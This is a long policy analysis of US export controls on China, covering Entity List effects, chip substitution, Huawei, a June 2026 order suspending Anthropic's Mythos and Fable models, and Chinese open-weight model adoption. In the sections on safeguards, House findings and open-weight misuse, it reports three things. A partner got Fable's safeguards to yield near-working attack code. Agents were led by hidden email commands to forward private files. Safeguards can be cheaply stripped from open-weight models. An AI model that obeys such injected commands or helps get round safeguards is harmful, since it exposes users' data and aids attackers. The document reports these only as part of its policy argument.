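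The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After the listing, they had fewer American co-inventors and patented less. Firms without such ties showed no decline, and by one measure they patented more. The most innovative firms, and firms in fields where China was already close to the United States, also had smaller declines. A listing therefore seems to do the most damage to companies that are still learning from Americans.

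Several other studies, including the one by Anwar, Hu and colleagues, found that listed Chinese firms became more innovative. Some of them measured innovation by dividing a firm's research spending by its total assets. Hayakawa and Yang show that this measure can mislead because the ratio rises when assets shrink, even if research spending stays the same. A firm with 100 million yuan of assets that spends 5 million on research has a ratio of 5 percent, which rises to 5.3 percent if its assets shrink to 94 million. In their main estimates for publicly traded firms between 2015 and 2022, assets fell by about 6 percent after a listing, and research spending did not change significantly. The fall in assets disappeared when they used another method, but they found no increase in research with either method.

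The financial damage may be much greater over a longer period. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024, including those of private firms. Over the five years after a listing, revenue was on average 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 percent lower and total assets 36 percent lower. The firms' ability to pay their debts did not change significantly.

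If a firm spends 10 percent of its revenue on research and its revenue falls by 58 percent, maintaining the same research spending would take 24 percent of its remaining revenue. A company can do that for a while if it receives subsidies, but probably not for long otherwise. Hayakawa and Yang followed firms for only about a year after their listing, which may be too short to see research budgets fall.

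The accounts can both understate and overstate the losses from being listed. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list had enough data, and the study required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so it leaves out firms that closed quickly. But a listed company can also move its business to a new, unlisted firm, and the accounts would then show a loss of revenue that the owners never suffered. The sample also consists mostly of small companies. Their average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan a year, which Huawei now takes in every seven hours.

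### Reconciling the studies

| Study | Restriction | Firms directly affected | Firms upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on 59 product categories | More research and patents | Many more related patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | 10% fewer patents | Modest increase in patents |
| Han and colleagues | Entity List | Less innovation, lower profits | More productive, more original research |
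| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | No clear change in research | Not measured |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 58% less revenue | Not measured |

The type of restriction explains part of the difference. A firm that lost one product under the 2007 rule could usually still buy other American parts, hire American consultants and sell to anyone. A company on the Entity List loses most of these inputs at once, and its partners may avoid it even where dealing with it is legal. A product rule also opens a whole national market to local suppliers, while the listing of a small company gives them only one customer, which may be struggling.

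The studies also cover different periods. The 2007 study follows firms for six years, long enough to develop a replacement. Most of the firms in the World Bank study had been on the list for only a year or two when the data ended, so the study may have captured the disruption but missed the recovery. In the accounts that Albertson and colleagues used, intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply after a listing but partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years.

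The studies agree most about upstream firms. Cao and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found more innovation in the fields whose technology the sanctioned firms' fields build on, and less in the fields that build on theirs. Both studies define "upstream" by patent citations rather than sales, and one, by a World Bank team, borrowed its method from the other, so they do not confirm each other independently. But the pattern fits what Liu and colleagues found with tax records. It is also what the toolmaker example would predict, since a restriction hurts companies that need the missing product but helps those that might make it.

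### Open AI models around US policy events

For AI itself, the evidence that controls redirect Chinese innovation is weaker. On GitHub, the website where programmers share code, a programmer can build on someone else's project by making a copy, called a fork. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

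After these events, the average project related to language models gained 0.143 more forks a week from developers the study associates with China, and 0.012 more from those it associates with the US. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The authors argue that uncertain access to American technology makes open models more valuable, because developers can run and modify them without permission.

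The locations of most of these developers were unknown, so the study inferred them from the time of day. It assigned every fork timestamped before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the whole working day in Berlin and Bangalore and the morning in New York. Some of the increase may therefore have come from developers in other countries.

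Other events may also have caused this result. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, 24 days after that month's export controls, and the launch would have drawn Chinese developers to open models even without the controls. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software, which accounts for changes that affected all programming, but not for a surge of interest in language models alone. With only four events, one or two coincidences could account for much of the result, which Jin and colleagues describe as an association.

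They also found that after October 2022, Chinese researchers published more papers than before, relative to Americans, on running and training models with less computing power. One would expect this from people who are short of chips. However, the comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of each country's output. China's AI research was growing faster than America's overall, so the gap could have widened in almost any subject.

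Beijing promoted open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, before the main chip controls. The controls probably strengthened this existing preference, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Chips: more incentive, fewer tools

The 2007 rule is only a partial guide to AI chips, because Washington has also restricted the machines and memory needed to make them. Chinese firms therefore have more reason to make AI chips but less ability to do so. Chinese toolmakers are in a similar position, because the equipment controls create a market for their machines, but they need foreign parts to build them.

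China began funding its chip industry heavily before the restrictions. It has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on the industry since 2014–15, according to CSIS, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS Act authorized. China aimed for domestic firms to supply 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent.

Chinese equipment makers have done better. They had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, but 25 percent by 2024 and 35 percent by 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, their share had reached 40 percent. Chinese factories were also buying many foreign machines in these years, so local firms were gaining share in a large market, not just filling gaps left by foreign suppliers.

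Most of these machines probably serve older manufacturing processes, for which Chinese factories could usually still buy American equipment. When a factory replaces an American machine that Washington would have let it buy, the American firm loses a sale, while China gives up only access it could have kept. Fear of future restrictions can therefore create a much larger opening for rivals than the current restrictions do.

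The domestic share of China's AI chip market is harder to interpret. The research firm TrendForce expects it to reach 50 percent in 2026, but a share can rise because imports collapse. If China used to buy 100 foreign chips and 20 local ones, and now buys 30 of each, the local share has tripled from 17 to 50 percent. But local sales have grown by only half, and China is buying half as many chips overall.

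Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells. Former ASML engineers worked on it, using parts from older ASML machines bought secondhand. The project shows how far China will go to replace a tool it lacks, but it still depends on foreign parts and experience. Turning a laboratory machine into one that can run day and night in a factory may also take years.

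### Huawei's recovery

Huawei is the best-known example of a company that survived American sanctions. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019 and then cut off its supply of advanced chips from TSMC. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 467.8 billion yuan (about $70 billion), according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). That is slightly more than in the first half of 2020, before the sanctions had their full effect. Huawei is again China's largest smartphone maker and is working to remove all foreign-made chips from its products.

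Huawei's recovery has been expensive. The company spent 121.4 billion yuan on research in the first half of the year, more than a quarter of its revenue. Profit fell by 36 percent to 23.8 billion yuan, which Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes mainly to research and more expensive components. Huawei is not publicly traded, and a company with outside shareholders might not have been able to accept this expense for so long.

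Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the 2019 listing than before it, although it took a larger share of a smaller revenue. Figures that Hayakawa and Yang collected show that spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19 percent a year. By 2022 it had reached 161.5 billion, having grown about 12 percent a year. Huawei spent more on research in half of 2026 than in all of 2018, but this increase can't simply be credited to the sanctions, since spending was already growing fast before them.

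The sanctions more clearly changed what Huawei researched. Huawei reports that over six years it has designed and mass-produced 381 chips with an approach that tries to shorten the time signals take to travel, instead of relying only on smaller transistors, according to the Chinese news report *上半年研发投入1213亿再创新高！华为赌未来，利润先靠边？* (凤凰网, 2026). Huawei would have had much less reason to try this approach if it could still order from TSMC. It expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, but that is only a plan, and it must also make such chips cheaply and in large numbers.

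Huawei is also a poor guide to what happens to the typical company on the Entity List, because it had an enormous research budget, a loyal home market and the state's support before the sanctions began. It is still the most important case, since its orders have probably helped Chinese suppliers more than those of any other listed firm.

### Beijing as a buyer of last resort

The Chinese government's own decisions have also guaranteed customers for domestic chipmakers. In 2024 it reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Its limits on purchases of Nvidia's H200 had a similar effect, and by July 2026 it was pressing AI companies directly to use more domestic chips, according to market sources cited in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026).

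American restrictions and pressure from Beijing are both pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips. In early December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Reuters' four sources linked the move to new American restrictions that threatened an important source of the companies' computing power. Beijing had been pressing for such a change for months, so the timing suggests that the American restrictions prompted a shift that Chinese pressure alone had not, though Reuters described a plan rather than completed purchases.

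Beijing also loosens its own restrictions when the shortage becomes too severe. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that in September 2026 it signaled that it might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers because AI firms were struggling to find enough computing power. So Chinese officials, like American ones, are weighing the current need for computing power against the future of their own industry.

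### Would China have done this anyway?

Supporters of the controls can reply, as Girishankar and Borman do, that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. The patent record supports this. Han and colleagues estimate that China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) traced scientific phrases in millions of Chinese patents back to earlier research papers. The share traced to papers from China rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025. It overtook the American share in 2021, a year before the main chip controls.

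Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. Their evidence applies less to restrictions on machines, because reading everything published about EUV lithography does not give a Chinese engineer an EUV machine.

The controls may still have sped up the shift to Chinese suppliers. After about seven years of heavy state support, Chinese toolmakers had no more than 15 percent of their home market in 2021, but by 2025 they had 35 percent. Better products and continued subsidies surely contributed. But American toolmakers have told CSIS that Chinese customers are deliberately replacing American equipment, and that their sales in China, though often still growing, are growing much more slowly as a result. The controls probably contributed to that.

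Rhodium's scenario of fast growth in Chinese chip output is somewhat more likely under strict controls than under loose ones, though the limits on equipment and memory make it less likely.

Lifting the controls would probably not reverse the shift to Chinese suppliers. A Chinese factory that has spent two years adapting its production to a local machine has little reason to switch back, especially if Washington could ban the foreign one again. The United States gains from a restriction only as long as China lacks a good substitute, but the Chinese supplier the restriction helped create may stay in business for decades.

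## Restricting AI models: the June 2026 order and Chinese open-weight models

Chip controls mainly keep goods from buyers in China, but on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted a product that customers worldwide were already using. It ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and withdrew the order 18 days later. Critics believe the episode drove customers toward Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

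### The 18 days

Anthropic considered its Mythos models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). In June the company released Fable 5 to the public, which was essentially Mythos with safeguards meant to block hacking and other dangerous uses.

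The letter came within days, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that some businesses that had built the new models into their work had to stop in the middle of a task.

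On June 26, a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable 5.

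### A letter to one company

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, the same kind it had sent Nvidia about the H20 chip in April 2025. The letter required a license for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

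The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 export control law lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

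Lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The legal definition of technology is information necessary for some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the order applied equally to users elsewhere, such as one in Toronto.

It was also unclear whether anything had been exported at all. When a user in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and only the answer travels. BIS's own advice had long been that remote access was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control:

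- The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
- Some answers, such as working attack code, may count as controlled technology, but most answers plainly do not.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually cut off, and this has the weakest legal footing.

Rozenshtein nonetheless considers the legal basis plausible and thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified if Anthropic's safeguards really did not work. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

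### The dispute over the safeguards

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, according to Sacks, imposed the control only after the company refused. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

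Anthropic described the same discovery as minor. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were simple, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a way to bypass them broadly. It added that no developer could yet promise perfect safeguards, so applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

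The two sides have not published enough for outsiders to settle this. Asking a model to fix a flaw shows an attacker where the flaw is, so an innocent-looking question can still be dangerous. But if other public models could find the same flaws, removing Fable did little to protect anyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who had seen the findings told the press the questions were ones "normal defenders would ask". CEPA points out that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

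Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar orders against models with comparable hacking ability. Two weeks after the order, however, another American developer limited the launch of its new models at the government's request.

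### Why a model is unlike a chip

Export controls can take effect faster on hosted AI models than on chips. A hosted model stays with its developer, which can cut off a customer at any moment, so a control can take effect within hours. Washington cannot switch off chips that Nvidia has already delivered, so a control on chips takes effect slowly, as the buyer's existing stock ages.

Customers can also react much faster. OpenRouter, an American service with more than 8 million users, lets them switch freely between more than 400 models. A Chinese model developer that wants Anthropic's customers only has to publish a file, which cloud companies elsewhere can run, whereas Huawei has to manufacture millions of chips without the best machines.

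This makes replacement a bigger problem for models than for chips. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers who lose an American model can do their work with an open-weight one. By the earlier formula for the price of denial, American firms lose 20 customers for every one who goes without. The share may well be that high for ordinary office work and programming, but in mid-2026 it was much lower for the hardest hacking tasks, at which the best open-weight models still failed. American companies would have lost far less business under a control limited to those tasks than under one covering every use of the model.

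Washington cannot recall Chinese open-weight models either. It faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption. Academic papers and open-source software spread the methods anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison fits open-weight models well but closed ones less well, because a small group of programmers could write encryption software, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a model like Mythos.

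### Whether Chinese models gained users

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* makes the strongest case that China gained. It reports that OpenRouter's users consumed 25 trillion tokens on Chinese models in the last week of June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. That was more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 percent more than they used on American models, which implies an American total of about 14 trillion.

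But Chinese models had been catching up on OpenRouter for months. In March, Congress's US-China commission noted that they led usage rankings there and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

| Period in 2026 | Chinese models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | Less than half the tokens of American models |
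| After February | Ahead of American models several times |
| June 8–14 | All of the four most-used models |
| Last week of June | 78% more tokens than American models |

The order arrived on the evening of June 12, so most of the week in which Chinese models held the top four places came before it. The doubling in June also includes the days before the order, and it coincided with the release of GLM-5.2, a popular Chinese model.

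Customers who lost Fable can account for only a small part of the increase. According to Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, Fable later made up about 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Even if every token from American models on OpenRouter had come from Anthropic, 6 percent would be less than 1 trillion tokens, while the use of Chinese models rose by more than 12 trillion. Fable's share may have been higher in its first days, or among OpenRouter's users, who are mostly engineers, but it would have had to be more than ten times as high to account for the whole rise.

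The order may also have frightened customers who had never used Fable. Nikkei Asia argues that the risk of a sudden cut-off led more companies to adopt Chinese models. That is plausible, but price gave them a strong reason too. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 on Fable 5, about 14 times as much. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded to rising fees by moving much of its work to Chinese models in June, and its chief executive said that this and other steps had cut its AI bill nearly in half.

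Chinese models' low prices also make token counts a poor measure of revenue. If American tokens cost ten times as much as Chinese tokens on average, American models still accounted for about 85 percent of spending on OpenRouter in the last week of June.

Spending by American businesses changed much less than the token counts. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that among businesses in Ramp's data that buy AI, 6.1 percent paid for a platform offering open-weight models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7 percent. If the June order had badly damaged American companies' trust in Anthropic, its share should have fallen in July.

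However, Ramp's data would miss changes among foreign companies, which had more to fear than American businesses from an order aimed at foreigners. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers also pays the developer nothing, so its switch may not show up as AI spending.

Companies have continued to adopt Chinese models since the order ended. In August the information company Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and its technology chief cited cost and specialization as the reasons. The legal technology firm Harvey built its new model on Kimi K3 and found that it beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. In late September the state newspaper China Daily reported in a headline, *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), the same kind of lead that Nikkei Asia had found in June. The order probably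 sped up some switching that would have happened anyway, but no published data isolate its effect.

### Two Chinese releases

GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order. Shares in its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday. The company wrote on social media that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai cannot have built the model in response to the order, since training and testing one takes far longer than a few days, but the order was excellent publicity for it.

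Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, after Fable returned, and published the weights on July 27. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had been available too briefly to have had much influence on K3. Given these dates, the June order probably had little influence on the model either.

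### Allies look for alternatives

Governments friendly to the United States had lost access to the models along with everyone else. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty, the ability to run critical systems without depending on foreign suppliers. The founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage said his country should become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defense, which would have moved business from one American company to another.

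Some observers thought Europeans were reading too much into the order. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that it was a response to a security problem, possibly a misguided one, and not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The wording supports his view, since the order treated every country alike. But the lack of any exemption for allies was part of what alarmed Europeans, and a hospital that loses a service is harmed whether or not it was the target.

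Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made its GPS signal less accurate for civilians until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with the United States because it could never be certain of access to GPS.

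Training a leading AI model is a harder goal than launching satellites because the cost of the most advanced models keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to train one today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money in three years. Two countries also control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such work.

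Running an existing model is much easier. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. One server can serve only a limited number of users, but a government could start with one and add more. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries keep control of where and how they run models, hold open-weight models in reserve and negotiate guaranteed access to the best closed ones.

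For now, the most capable open-weight models are usually Chinese. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer them to American frontier models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The State Department has tried to prevent this by recruiting partners for American technology, and 35 countries signed a declaration on AI in the weeks around the order. The United Arab Emirates, a partner in the department's program, said it was "too early to tell" how the order would affect the spread of American AI.

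A country that switches to Chinese models may also become dependent on Beijing. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, accepts that nobody can take back a downloaded model, but argues that its users will need the next version. They may also build up staff, software and cloud contracts that suit one Chinese family of models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's best models. If it adopts them, foreign users will keep the models they have already downloaded, which will slowly go out of date, so at first they will lose less than Fable's users did in June.

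### The House report on Chinese models

Congress was already worried about Chinese models before the order. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, including Homeland Security, opened an investigation into American companies' use of the models. In November they reported that the models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to trace, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

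The rental platform Airbnb told investigators that Qwen models helped handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

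The chairmen compare these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought despite official warnings, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. The comparison is useful for a company like DoorDash, whose systems may come to depend on a particular model. It is weaker as an argument about sabotage, because a downloaded model can run without any connection to its maker. The committees also accept that running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

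The model may still behave badly. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models, according to *Red Lines*, a report from the think tank CNAS (2026). Such an agent might read an email containing a hidden command and forward private files to a stranger. Any criminal could exploit this weakness, so its presence does not show that the Chinese government planted it, but the company using the agent suffers whether or not the weakness was deliberate. Ordinary tests may also miss flaws that appear only in unusual circumstances.

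*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build competitive American open-weight models. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

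Cautious customers could use an American open-weight model without the risk that the US or Chinese government would withdraw it, but the US government would also be unable to withdraw it from an enemy.

### The case for holding dangerous models back

A model that can find serious flaws in any major operating system can help both a hospital's security team and criminals attacking the hospital. Supporters of restriction argue that the risk of some customers buying a Chinese model instead does not justify a government letting anyone in the world use such a model. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It had restricted the Mythos models itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the order that the government should be able to block models that independent tests show to be unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and the company objected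 to the June order largely because it had no such process behind it.

Open-weight models limit how long a restriction can work. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. According to the House report, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore kept that level of ability from most attackers for about five months.

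Five months is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. The early-access program helped them do so by giving Mythos to selected institutions in allied countries. The June order shut out defenders as well as attackers, interrupting such work for two weeks until the second letter readmitted approved organizations. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models, though some of those researchers may have been best able to fix the safeguards.

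Attackers have already used open-weight models. The House chairmen describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen treat the breaches as a warning about Chinese models, but the warning applies equally to open-weight models from any country.

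A company that hosts its own model can monitor it for misuse. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using its servers, and it keeps the data of Fable's users for 30 days partly to detect such misuse. A hacker who downloads an open-weight model leaves no record with its developer. If an export order pushes foreign users from hosted American models to downloaded Chinese ones, American companies can no longer detect the dangerous users among them. But Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign only after the hackers had broken into several organizations, so for the most capable models, monitoring alone may catch misuse too late.

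## How China uses Western dependence on its materials

A country under export restrictions can replace what it can no longer buy, and it can also withhold something the other side needs. Since 2023 China has withheld gallium, germanium and rare earths, and in 2025 the resulting shortages led the United States to suspend one of its export controls.

Retaliation works best with goods that earn the seller little but that the buyer cannot get elsewhere. If China stopped exporting toys, it would lose a large business, and American shops would order from Vietnam. Rare earths and the magnets made from them make up only about 0.1 percent of China's export income, but a carmaker cannot finish a $40,000 car without a few dollars' worth of magnets. For some of these materials, other suppliers can replace almost none of what China withholds.

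### Where the dependence lies

Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminum ore, and China produces about 98 percent of the world's new supply. Chips made from gallium compounds handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon chips do, so manufacturers use them in military radars, phone transmitters and power supplies. China also refines about 60 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into thermal cameras, optical fiber and solar cells for satellites.

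China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is the tighter bottleneck because the metals are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of steps. For years the only large American mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent most of its output to China for processing. Small amounts of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium keep magnets strong in the heat of a missile or an electric car's motor. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the insides of jet engines and chipmaking machines.

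A mineral embargo would affect the chip industry through the magnets, lasers and coatings in the machines that make chips. It would not directly stop production of Nvidia's processors, which are made of silicon.

American manufacturers use only about 20 tons of gallium metal a year, which would cost $12 million at $600 a kilogram. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of GDP. A ban could stop production of particular radars or sensors, but it would not cause a recession. The small market helps explain Western dependence on China, since few Western companies would build a plant to compete for $12 million in sales.

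### From licenses to bans

According to CSIS, China's 2020 Export Control Law borrows heavily from the American system, including the use of lists of controlled items and restricted organizations. Several of China's mineral controls followed American or allied measures within days or weeks.

| Chinese measure | What came just before | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment | In force |
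| December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | US controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| December 2024: ban on all dual-use goods for US military users | The same US controls | In force |
| April 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | US tariffs | In force |
| October 2025: five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | US affiliates rule | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

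China required licenses for gallium and germanium exports to every destination. Exports almost stopped in the first weeks while companies waited for approval, then partly recovered. By the end of 2024, both metals cost about twice as much in Europe as they had before the controls. By 2025, gallium cost more than twice as much in Europe as in China. This price gap is a rough measure of the shortage, like the premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Nvidia chips.

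The ban of December 2024 came one day after the US package on equipment and memory. Its text, as given in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers. Some material still reached the United States. In the following months, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose to many times their usual level, although neither country mines much antimony. A few tons of metal are easier to relabel than a shipment of AI servers, so Chinese controls are probably evaded at least as much as American ones.

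The rare earth controls of April 2025 hurt much more. Within about a month, the European price of dysprosium had tripled to around $850 a kilogram. CSIS reports that China stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. China still exported some finished magnets, but in May only about a quarter as many as a year before. Ford had to close its Chicago factory for a week.

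Chip controls, which critics sometimes blame for this shortage, are only partly responsible, because Beijing introduced the April licenses in response to President Trump's tariffs. The dispute over Huawei's chips made the shortage worse, but China might well have used rare earths in a trade war even if Washington had never restricted chip exports.

### What Washington gave up

At first the Trump administration retaliated with its own export restrictions. It sent companies letters requiring licenses to export chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, to China, and it suspended existing licenses for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June 2025 the two sides agreed that China would license rare earth exports, and that the United States would lift the new restrictions and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20. The US government thus reversed its position on the H20 partly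 to obtain minerals.

CSIS reports that Beijing moved money to Chinese makers of chip design software during the few weeks of the American restriction, and that its sense of urgency continued after the settlement ended the restriction. By using the software as leverage in negotiations, Washington gave China another reason to replace it.

The next round began with the affiliates rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. According to the Federal Register, the stakes of different listed firms count together, so the rule covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another. Exporters therefore had to trace the owners of every customer.

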